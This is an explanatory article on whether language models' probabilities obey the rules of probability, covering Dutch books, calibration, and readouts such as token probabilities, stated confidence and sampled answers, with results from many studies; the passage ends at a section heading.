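# Coherence of language model probabilities across different ways of asking

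## What it means for probabilities to fit together

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. People now ask these models questions that are best answered with a probability, such as whether a study supports a medical claim or whether a share price will rise tomorrow. There are several ways to get a probability from a model and many ways to word the question. Researchers who study coherence examine whether the resulting probabilities fit together.

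*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives a small example of probabilities that do not fit together. Given the same claim and the same evidence, a model assigns probability 0.7 to "the claim is supported" and 0.6 to "the claim is ...". Either number seems plausible on its own, but exactly one of the two statements is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1 rather than 1.3.

Bets show the problem with this. If each probability is the fair price, in dollars, of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true, a bookmaker can sell both tickets to someone who trusts the model, one for $0.70 and the other for $0.60.

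| | If the claim is supported | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker receives for the two tickets | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| Bookmaker pays on the winning ticket | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Bookmaker keeps | $0.30 | $0.30 |

If the numbers had been 0.4 and 0.3, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets for $0.70 and collected $1 on one of them. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit by either buying or selling both tickets unless the two prices add up to exactly $1. A set of bets that wins money from someone whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities permits one if and only if it breaks the rules of probability.

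According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the loss is "sure" only in the sense that it follows if the parties place and settle the bets. A person can refuse to bet, or can meet a careless bookmaker who takes the wrong side of the bets and gives them a sure gain. Philosophers therefore disagree about whether exposure to a Dutch book makes a person irrational. That dispute matters less for testing a model, where the bets are a way to detect whether two or more numbers contradict each other, and by how much.

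### The rules

P(A) is the probability of a statement A. Under the standard axioms, no probability is negative, a statement that must be true has probability 1, and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true. The rules that researchers check in language models follow from these axioms and the definition of conditional probability (the probability of one thing supposing another is true).

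| Rule | In words | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A statement and its negation share all the probability | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Rain 0.7, so no rain 0.3 |
| Partition | If exactly one option is true, the options sum to one | P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) = 1 | Win 0.5, draw 0.3, so loss 0.2 |
| Conjunction | Two things together are no likelier than either alone | P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B) | Rain 0.7, so rain and cold at most 0.7 |
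| Implication | If A guarantees B, then B is at least as likely as A | P(A) ≤ P(B) | Snow on Monday 0.1, so snow this week at least 0.1 |
| Conditional probability | The chance of both is the chance of one times the chance of the other given it | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | Rain 0.7, cold given rain 0.5, so both 0.35 |

Some of these rules are special cases of others. A statement and its negation form a partition with two options. "Rain and cold" implies "rain", so the conjunction rule follows from the implication rule. The probability of a conjunction also has a lower bound. If rain has probability 0.7 and cold has probability 0.6, "rain and cold" must have probability at least 0.3.

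When someone splits a question into smaller ones, the conditional rule determines how the answers must combine. Since it either rains or does not, P(cold) must equal P(rain) × P(cold given rain) + P(no rain) × P(cold given no rain). If someone gives 0.7 for rain, 0.5 for cold given rain and 0.2 for cold given no rain, they are committed to 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41 for cold, even if they have never considered that question directly.

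A set of probabilities is coherent when all of them can come from one probability distribution. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) express this using the combinations of true (1) and false (0) that logic allows. Probabilities are coherent when they are a weighted average of these combinations. A claim and its negation have two, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Weights of 55 and 45 percent give the coherent pair (0.55, 0.45), but no choice of weights gives (0.7, 0.6). In the paper's own example, E implies F, so the allowed combinations are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A forecast of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F is incoherent because none of these combinations has a larger value for E than for F, so no weighted average of them does either.

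Coherence is a property of a whole set of answers. A single probability for a claim that could turn out true or false is always coherent. Checking answers in pairs can also miss incoherence. Suppose exactly one of three applicants will get a job, and a model gives each of them a probability of 0.5. Any two of these answers are compatible, but all three add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

### Agreement between readouts and agreement between statements

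A readout is a procedure for extracting a probability from a model. One readout takes the probability that the model gives to "yes" as its next word, and another has the model write down a number. Discussions often confuse the question of whether different readouts agree about the same statement with the question of whether a single readout gives related statements probabilities that fit together.

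Coherence within each readout does not guarantee agreement between readouts, or the reverse. Suppose one readout returns 0.9 for a claim and 0.1 for its negation, while another returns 0.6 and 0.4. Both obey the negation rule, but they differ by 0.3 on the claim. If both instead return 0.7 for the claim and 0.6 for its negation, they agree exactly, but both are incoherent because the probabilities sum to 1.3.

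Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, asks for both properties at once. The paper uses the economists' term "law of one price" for the requirement that a proposition have the same probability in every question format. If a model gives a proposition a probability of 0.6 in one format and 0.9 in another, a bettor can buy at 0.6, sell at 0.9 and keep the difference. In tests on fairly small models, Dragonevskiy found that answers within one format were close to coherent, but that bets across formats and bets on negations could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked.

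A change of format might itself be evidence about a claim. If people who write in a certain style assert the claim more often, a model trained on their writing has some reason to give it a higher probability in text of that style. Dragonevskiy accepts that this describes the training text but denies that it applies when someone uses the model, because a person asking a question chooses the language and format freely, and the choice reveals nothing about whether the claim is true. This reply is convincing as long as the two forms of the question mean the same thing, which takes some care to arrange. A multiple-choice question asks which of the listed options fits best, while a yes-or-no question about one option doesn't mention the others. Li and colleagues therefore repeat the full list of options in every question and state that exactly one applies.

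*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) argues that probabilities should fit together even when they come from separate conversations with no memory between them. If a person says in one conversation how likely rain is, and in another how likely rain and cold together are, the conjunction rule still applies to the two answers, because both are about the same weather.

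### Calibration and accuracy

Most evaluations of model probabilities measure calibration rather than coherence. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, averaged over many cases. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) explains it with weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days for which they gave a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability they state.

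A forecaster can be calibrated and still be useless. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Matta and colleagues apply this example to language models. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time and attaches 0.8 to every answer. The usual error measure sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. All of this model's answers fall into one bin, where the two figures match, so the error is zero. The same rule would give 0.8 to each of two rival answers to one question. Calibration also depends on the set of questions. Among only those the model got wrong, 0.8 is far too high.

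A model can be well calibrated and still give incoherent probabilities on individual cases. In an invented example, a model answers both the positive and the negated question about each of 100 claims, half of which are supported.

| Number of claims | "Supported" | "Not supported" | Sum | Actually supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 12 |
| 25 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 23 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3 |
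| 25 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 12 |

Of the 50 claims to which the model gives a probability of 0.7 for "supported", 35 are supported, or 70 percent. Of the 50 to which it gives 0.7 for "not supported", 35 are not supported. Its 0.3 answers also match the observed frequencies. The model is therefore calibrated on each question, but for half the claims the sum of its two answers differs from one by 0.4.

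Coherence and calibration overlap. Li and colleagues point out that when exactly one of three labels applies to each item, one third of all statements of the form "the label is X" are true. A model that gives these statements an average probability above one third is therefore both incoherent and miscalibrated, and a researcher can establish this without knowing any of the correct labels. Dawid also proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, though the forecaster may turn out to be wrong. Dawid thought this an embarrassment for the theory of coherence, since it forbids forecasters to doubt their own calibration however poor their record.

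Coherent probabilities, like calibrated ones, can be uninformative. For example, a forecaster could answer 1/3 to "the label is X" and 2/3 to "the label is not X" for each of those three labels, whatever the item. Li and colleagues note that these answers satisfy every rule they test but convey nothing about the item. The answers are also calibrated over the full set of labels.

Coherent probabilities can also be overconfident. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150 percent. This forecaster gives every event a probability of 1 or 0, depending on whether it fits that outcome. These probabilities form a valid distribution, so no bookmaker can build a Dutch book against the forecaster, even though the forecaster will be wrong almost every time.

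Accuracy, the closeness of forecasts to what actually happened, is measured separately from coherence. A common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The pair 0.7 and 0.6 scores 0.225 if the claim is supported and 0.325 if it is not. Subtracting 0.15 from each number gives the coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45, which scores 0.2025 and 0.3025. The coherent pair does better in both cases, so one can recommend it before knowing the truth. Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better however events turn out. The result holds for the Brier score and every other "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really think.

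The theorem guarantees that each incoherent forecast can be improved, but a coherent forecast can still score worse than an incoherent one. If the claim is supported, a forecast that gave it no chance of being supported is coherent but has a Brier score of 1, far worse than the incoherent pair's 0.225.

### Decisions and beliefs

Software increasingly acts on such probabilities without a person reading them. Li and colleagues describe systems that flag a claim when the probability of "yes" passes a threshold, or that use the probability to decide whether to call in a human. In the opening example, both "supported" and "not supported" pass a threshold of 0.5, so what the system does depends on which question its programmer wrote. Matta and colleagues raise the same concern about rules for when a model should decline to answer or hand the question to a stronger model. Andrews and Sarkar observe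 that people also consult models directly about the chances of major life events and natural disasters, and may assume that the forecasts are consistent with one another.

Researchers also use these numbers as evidence of what a model believes. A degree of belief in a proposition is called a credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80 percent confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it, and most philosophers in the Bayesian tradition think that a person's credences ought to obey the rules of probability. Whether language models have credences at all is disputed, but much research treats the question as at least testable. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) examines whether the probabilities a model writes down reflect beliefs that drive its choices, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*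 (2026) treats a single written probability as a measurement of an underlying belief. If the model's answers are incoherent, that measurement depends on which question is asked. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a claim is supported and 0.6 that it is not, a researcher who asked only the first question would record a credence of 0.7 that the claim is supported, while one who asked only the second would record 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

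## Token probabilities, stated probabilities and sampled answers

The number that a researcher records also depends on the readout. Every readout in common use starts from the same calculation. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A formula known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

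P(token) = exp(logit of the token / T) ÷ sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, which the user can often set. At T = 1, the program draws the next token from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor likely tokens more strongly, and at T = 0 the program always takes the most likely one. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation.

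The meaning of these probabilities depends on how the model was trained. Developers first train a base model to predict text, so its probabilities estimate how an existing passage continues. They then train it further to follow instructions and give good answers, which is called post-training. The resulting instruction-tuned model's probabilities describe which replies this training favored. Most people use instruction-tuned models, and several readouts work less well on them.

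### The probability of "yes"

The simplest readout asks a yes-or-no question and looks up the probability that the reply starts with "yes". The model also gives some probability to other openings, so researchers usually divide by the total for the two answers:

p = P("yes") ÷ (P("yes") + P("no"))

If "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, p is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. It is also 0.75 if "yes" has 0.06 and "no" has 0.02, although 92 percent of the probability is then on other openings, such as "That depends". Because p is the same in both cases, researchers should also report the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

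One word can also correspond to several tokens, because "Yes", "yes" and the same words with a leading space can be separate entries in a model's vocabulary. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) therefore adds up the probabilities of the common variants of each answer word. The sum still misses replies that give the same answer in another way, though the instruction-tuned models in the paper's tests put almost all their probability on the expected words.

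The readout works only if the first token settles the answer. A reply can begin with "Yes" and continue "that is what many people believe, but it is wrong". *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the full answers that instruction-tuned models wrote to multiple-choice questions, and found a large mismatch between the two. The first-token readout was also more sensitive to the prompt's format and more biased toward particular options. The paper warned mainly about sensitive topics, where models often refuse to answer.

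*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B put an average probability of 0.995 on its most likely first token when solving math problems. When the researchers forced it to start with a less likely token, its solutions were correct about as often, so the 0.995 reflected a habit of phrasing. The first word of a yes-or-no answer carries more content than the first word of a math solution, but the same habits can take probability away from both "yes" and "no".

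### The likelihood of a whole answer

Many questions have answers longer than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 given token 1) × P(token 3 given tokens 1 and 2) × …

A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a likelihood of 0.36. A ten-token answer whose tokens all have probability 0.9 has a likelihood of only 0.35. To avoid penalizing long answers, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is their product raised to the power of one over the number of tokens. The short answer then scores 0.71 and the long one 0.90.

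The geometric mean is useful for ranking answers, but it isn't the probability of any event. If the two answers in this example are mutually exclusive, their likelihoods add up to 0.71, which is consistent with the rules of probability, but their geometric means add up to 1.61. A researcher who tested the partition rule on these scores would report a violation that came entirely from the averaging.

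The likelihood is a genuine probability, but it is the probability of a particular string of words. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) is named for the resulting problem, which is that different wordings of one idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. Its example asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and offers "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub" and "A bathtub", which are right but not on the list, leaving little for "Whirlpool bath", the only sensible option.

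The competition can reverse a model's ranking of two answers. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, ranked "USA" above "Canada". When Holtzman and colleagues replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it ranked "Canada" first. Both spellings name the same country, so replacing one with the other could not change a credence about countries.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed correcting for rare wordings by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:".

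score = P(answer given the question) ÷ P(answer given the neutral phrase)

With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 61.0 to 66.7 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6 to 53.5 percent, while averaging over tokens raised it to 77.2 percent. The corrected score is also not a probability, since it can exceed 1. For example, if a question raises an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the score is 10.

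*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition between wordings cannot change the chosen answer when all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35 and everything else has 0.10, the second option would reach only 0.45 even if all of the 0.10 belonged to its synonyms. The probability of the top option could still be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, which matters when checking whether probabilities add up but not when only choosing the best answer.

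### Judging a proposed answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied a readout that avoids this competition. The model first proposes an answer. The researcher then shows it the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True":

P(True) = P("True" given the question and the proposed answer)

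"Bathtub" and "Whirlpool bath" can both have a P(True) near 1, because their probabilities no longer have to add up to a fixed total. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and that P(True) gave useful estimates of whether a model's own answers were right. Later work showed that such results depend heavily on post-training and the exact prompt.

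P(True) relies on the model judging the content of an answer apart from its wording and origin. In a closely related task, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had five instruction-tuned models write a probability for an answer supplied by the researchers. On average, the models gave a correct answer a probability only 0.056 higher than they gave a plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave both answers the same probability in 46 percent of pairs, and gave the wrong answer a higher probability in 22 percent.

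In Kim and Kang's experiments, the wording of an answer affected the stated probability more than its correctness did. For trivia questions with several accepted answers, replacing the first listed alias with the standard form raised the stated probability by 0.114, although both were correct. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own answer a probability 0.044 higher than another model's wrong answer. The prompt did not say who had written either answer, so the difference may reflect agreement with the content rather than a preference for the source. Kim and Kang measured probabilities that the model wrote as numbers, not the probability it assigned to "True", but in both tasks the model judges an answer it is given.

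### Stated numbers

The stated probability is the easiest readout to collect. The researcher asks how likely an answer is to be correct, on a scale such as 0 to 100, and converts the reply into a probability. For a reply c on a scale from l to u, the conversion is

p = (c − l) ÷ (u − l)

Asking a model to state a probability works even when a company does not give users access to token probabilities. It assumes that the model has some internal estimate, can report it, and uses the scale as the researcher intends.

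Stated probabilities cluster on a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, math and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78 to 92 percent of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 95 in 42 percent of cases and was right in 85 percent of those. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68 percent of cases and was right in only 79 percent of those.

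*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports the same pattern when models sort texts into categories. When labelling film reviews as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values, ranging from 0.6 to 0.98, and more than half of its replies were exactly 0.95. With so few values, small changes in a threshold can have large effects. Discarding the 23.6 percent of reviews with the lowest confidence left 97.9 percent accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98 percent required raising the threshold to the next available value, which discarded 39.7 percent of the reviews.

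A smaller model's stated confidence can carry almost no information about whether its answer is correct. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B gave confidence at the top of the scale for 97.7 percent of trivia questions but answered only 57.2 percent correctly. Cacioli also measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure of how spread out the first-token probabilities were. The first-token probabilities therefore contained information about the model's errors that its stated confidence mostly left out.

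The stated confidences of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also cluster. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled replies from three such models and found that fewer than 5 percent of stated confidences were below 0.5, with high values common even for wrong answers. They then trained one model with rewards for accurate confidence. This reduced its average calibration error, but the model still stated few distinct values. Such training adjusts only the values a model produces, so values it almost never writes get almost no reinforcement. From an easier math test to a harder one, the trained model's success rate fell by 39.1 percent, while its mean confidence fell by only 9.7 percent.

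Using a scale from 0 to 20 helps a little. Dai and Wang measured how much of the available information about correctness the stated numbers captured, with 1 as the ideal. For GPT-5.2 this rose from 0.92 on the usual scale to 0.95 on the 0 to 20 scale, and every other model improved as well. A scale from 60 to 100 worked badly. The models kept writing numbers near the top, but a reply of 95 converts to 0.95 on the usual scale and only 0.875 on this one.

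*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale and whether the prompt used the word "probability" or "confidence", and found that larger models gave more stable replies across prompts. Even a stable preference for round numbers can break the rules of probability slightly. For example, a model that writes only multiples of five cannot give three equally likely options equal numbers that add up to 100.

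### The probabilities behind the digits

When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these to compute an expected value. If P₁(d) is the probability that the tens digit is d and P₂(d) the probability that the units digit is d, then

expected value = sum of 10d × P₁(d) + sum of d × P₂(d), for d from 0 to 9

Suppose the tens digit of a model's reply is 9 with probability 0.7, 8 with probability 0.2 and 7 with probability 0.1, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The tens digit contributes 63 + 16 + 7 = 86 to the expected value, and the units digit contributes 4. The expected value is therefore 90, although the most likely reply is 95.

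The formula is an approximation because it treats the two digits as independent. The usual interfaces return the units probabilities only for the tens digit that the model wrote, so an exact calculation would need a separate run for each possible tens digit. The method also requires a model that treats each digit as one token, and the formula as written does not cover 100, which has three digits.

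On four classification tasks, the expected value had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with the plain stated number. It took at least 630 distinct values on each task, while the stated number took at most 12. With the expected value, a user in the film-review example could reach 98 percent accuracy by discarding 28.1 percent of the reviews. But the average calibration error barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The method separates cases that have the same stated number, but it doesn't correct a general tendency to state high numbers.

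It also relies on the spread over digits reflecting degrees of confidence. A model that is equally ready to write 5 and 95 has an expected value of 50, a number it would never write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, give a further reason to read the spread with care. They apply the softmax to the tokens for the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and train the model to reduce the expected squared error:

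loss = sum of qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

Here qᵢ is the probability that the model writes the number i, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They proved that the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. A perfectly trained model with a 70 percent chance of being right would write 70 with probability 1. Its spread over numbers would be zero no matter how unsure it was of the answer.

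### Counting sampled answers

Another approach is to ask the same question many times at a temperature above zero and count the replies. Since wording varies, the researcher first groups replies that have the same meaning. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, write the underlying quantity as

π(x) = sum of P(y) over all replies y that state outcome x

The share of sampled replies that state x is an estimate of π(x). "Bathtub" and "A bathtub" now count toward the same total, so probability is no longer split between wordings, but the estimate depends on how answers are grouped. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) lists three ways to decide whether two answers agree: exact match, sufficient word overlap, or another language model's judgment. An exact match would separate "the USA" from "America", while a lenient judge might merge two dates that differ by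 a year.

Estimating a probability precisely from sampled answers takes many samples, which costs money. If the true probability is p, the standard error of the frequency across n samples is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a true probability of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.23 with four samples and still about 0.05 with a hundred. With four samples, the frequency can also take only five values.

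The share of samples in which a model gives an answer equals its credence in that answer only if it gives answers in proportion to its beliefs. People usually don't answer this way. Someone who thinks rain is 70 percent likely and must answer "rain" or "no rain" will say "rain" every time. Ten identical answers would show which outcome that person thinks is more likely, but not whether their credence was 0.51 or 0.99.

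Base models come closer to the required behavior. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) sampled answers from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. On math questions, the same models became miscalibrated when they wrote out their steps before answering. Post-training could also undo the calibration.

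Repeating a single prompt also doesn't show how its wording affects the answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that samples from Llama 2 were better calibrated when they were spread over many paraphrases of the question.

### One question through three readouts

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a task where the correct probability is known. They told the model that outcome A has probability 0.7 and outcome B has 0.3, and asked it to draw one outcome in each of 200 separate calls at temperature 1. In another call, they asked it to describe the distribution. They also read the logits of its answers.

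| Readout | How to get it | Value for A |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Ask for the distribution in one call | 0.70 |
| Sampling frequency | Count the outcomes of 200 calls | 1.00 |
| Token probability | Apply the softmax to the top two logits | At least 0.977 |

The last value follows from the smallest gap between the top two logits in any of their tests, which was 3.75. The softmax turns a gap of g into odds of exp(g) to 1, so even that gap gives the top option 1/(1 + exp(−3.75)) = 0.977 of the probability the two share. Other gaps exceeded 16. When an answer is one token long and the temperature is 1, the sampling frequency is an estimate of the token probability, so their agreement here is no extra evidence about what the model believes.

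Raising the temperature would not have made the sampled answers follow odds of 70 to 30. With a logit gap of 14, that would take a temperature near 17, and the interface allowed at most 2. When Jang and colleagues swapped the two probabilities, GPT-4o switched to answering B every time. It had evidently used the numbers in the prompt, but to pick the more likely outcome rather than to draw at random.

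The sampling readout depends on the model's ability to act as a random device, so this test matters even though that ability, which people also lack, may have little to do with belief. GPT-4o is a poor random device. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 percent of calls. The same difference between sampled and stated distributions appeared when Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o to predict American survey answers. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 to 1. Pooling the answers of simulated respondents gave an error of 0.46, and asking once for the whole distribution gave 0.22.

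Post-training appears to cause much of the difficulty models have in sampling from a given distribution. In three model families, the instruction-tuned version was worse at this than its base model. The average distance from the target distribution rose from 0.19 to 0.34, from 0.20 to 0.45, and from 0.20 to 0.54. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every training stage, the distance rose at each stage, from 0.236 to 0.442 overall. Further training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect on another model.

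Models can also fail by favoring the less likely outcome, rather than by always choosing the likelier one. Arabi and colleagues described a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads to a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and it gave the token "Heads" a probability of 0.678. The same model could state the correct parameters at least 90 percent of the time for most kinds of distribution they tested. Training it to sample properly lowered the probability of heads to 0.041, still about eight times the correct value.

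### Where the stated number comes from

The readouts also differ on factual questions, where no prompt supplies the right probability. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They converted each class to the midpoint of its range, such as 0.85 for "Highly likely", and compared these values with the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.

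Within the same run, the token probabilities had a correlation of 0.23 with stated confidence and explained 4.9 percent of its variance. When the model rated the same answers in a separate run, the token probabilities explained 8.4 percent. Six summaries of the token probabilities, including the lowest and the first, together explained 10.0 percent.

Some of the mismatch is noise. The model's ratings of the same answers correlated at only 0.63 between the two runs, which limits how closely any other measure could track them. The readouts also measure different things, since the log-probability of an answer falls when there are other good ways to phrase it. Still, the two were about equally good at spotting errors, with an AUROC of 0.75 for token probabilities and 0.71 for stated confidence, even though they agreed only weakly about individual answers.

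Kumaran and colleagues also asked when the model computes its confidence. It might do so only when it reaches the request for a rating, or it might form an estimate while finishing the answer and retrieve it later. In their prompt, a line break separated the answer from the request. The model processes text from left to right, so any confidence estimate at the line break must have been formed before the model reached the request.

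They tested this by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each of its 62 layers. They took the average difference between activations on high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. The same change at the last token before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the line break.

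To test whether the activations at the line break held only information about what the answer was, the researchers replaced them with activations from a different question. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating, and activations from a high-confidence answer raised it. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between answers of equal confidence. The researchers also erased the content of the answer by replacing its tokens with averages, then restored only the activations at the line break. This recovered about 24 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

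They also cut the connections that carry information from earlier text to the last token before the rating. Cutting those from the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than a control did. With a short prompt, cutting those from the line break changed about 21 percent. With the longer prompt, the same cut had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the many tokens in between.

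The experiments support the view that the model forms an estimate as it finishes the answer and retrieves it when asked. Activations at the line break explained 38 percent of the variance in stated confidence beyond what the token probabilities explained, so stated confidence is far from a copy of the token probabilities. Results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small, except that disabling the line break alone made no difference in Magistral, apparently because the written reasoning carried the same information. Whether stated probabilities are accurate and whether hidden activations also distinguish true statements from false ones are separate questions.

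### Agreement depends on what researchers compare

Other studies show how much the result depends on which quantities are compared. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found little or no correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities in Llama3-70B and Aya23. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found strong positive correlations in reasoning models, but it compared stated confidence with a score based on words in the reasoning that tend to accompany correct or incorrect solutions, not with the probability of the answer. Its result is therefore compatible with a weak link between stated confidence and the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

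Correlations also don't measure differences in level. A stated probability that was always 0.3 higher than the token probability would correlate with it perfectly. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token confidence on the same items, and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy.

Researchers have disagreed about which method is best. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that in models trained on human feedback, stated probabilities were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Some later studies favored token probabilities for less common questions, and others favored agreement among samples. Kim and Kang showed that part of the disagreement can come from the measurement itself.

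They combined five models with four sets of questions, which gave 20 settings. In each, they held the model's answers, stated probabilities and correctness labels fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they computed its token score, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. That text was either just the question followed by "Answer:" or the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

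| Readout | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.702 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token score in the original prompt | 0.757 |

After the bare question, the stated probability looks clearly better than the token score at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the token score looks clearly better in the original prompt. The ranking reversed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only those where the difference was statistically clear in both versions. By the same count, the ranking on calibration error also reversed in 8 settings, but not in a consistent direction. The average token score rose from 0.149 after the bare question, where it was mostly too low, to 0.732 in the original prompt, where it was always too high. Which average was closer to the model's accuracy depended on how hard the questions were.

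Most of the change came from the instruction. Telling the model to reply with a short guess had a large effect even without a request for a probability. A likely reason is that different wordings of an answer compete for probability, though Kim and Kang do not attribute the change to any single element of the prompt. After a bare question, an instruction-tuned model tends to start a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a one-word answer. Kim and Kang's multiple-choice tests fit this explanation. When the prompt listed the options and the models replied with a letter, changing the prompt moved the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average and never reversed it. This result also narrows the warning from *My Answer is C*, because token probabilities are steadier when the prompt allows only a few possible replies.

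Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt gives a neutral token probability, and recommend measuring it in the prompt where someone will use it. A token probability therefore depends on both the answer and the prompt, so in a coherence test, the prompts for two statements must be as alike as possible before a mismatch counts against the model. The choice of readout also matters. Two readouts of one model can err in opposite directions on a negated question, and a readout that returns only 0 and 1 can satisfy the negation rule however uncertain the model is.

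## Negation, and choices split into yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues tested whether language models' probabilities follow the rules of probability on items with three possible labels, of which exactly one applies. Each item has a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis definitely false, and "neutral" otherwise. In one item, the premise is that routine screening for substance abuse will require emergency clinicians to feel responsible for the problem, and the hypothesis is that routine screening has no impact on preventing substance abuse. Of 100 people who had judged this item, 3 chose entailment, 37 neutral and 60 contradiction.

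The researchers asked each system three yes-or-no questions about every label X:

- Is it true that the label is X?
- Is it true that the label is not X?
- Is it true that the label is either Y or Z (the other two labels)?

They also asked once which label applies, which makes ten questions per item.

### Seven checks on one item

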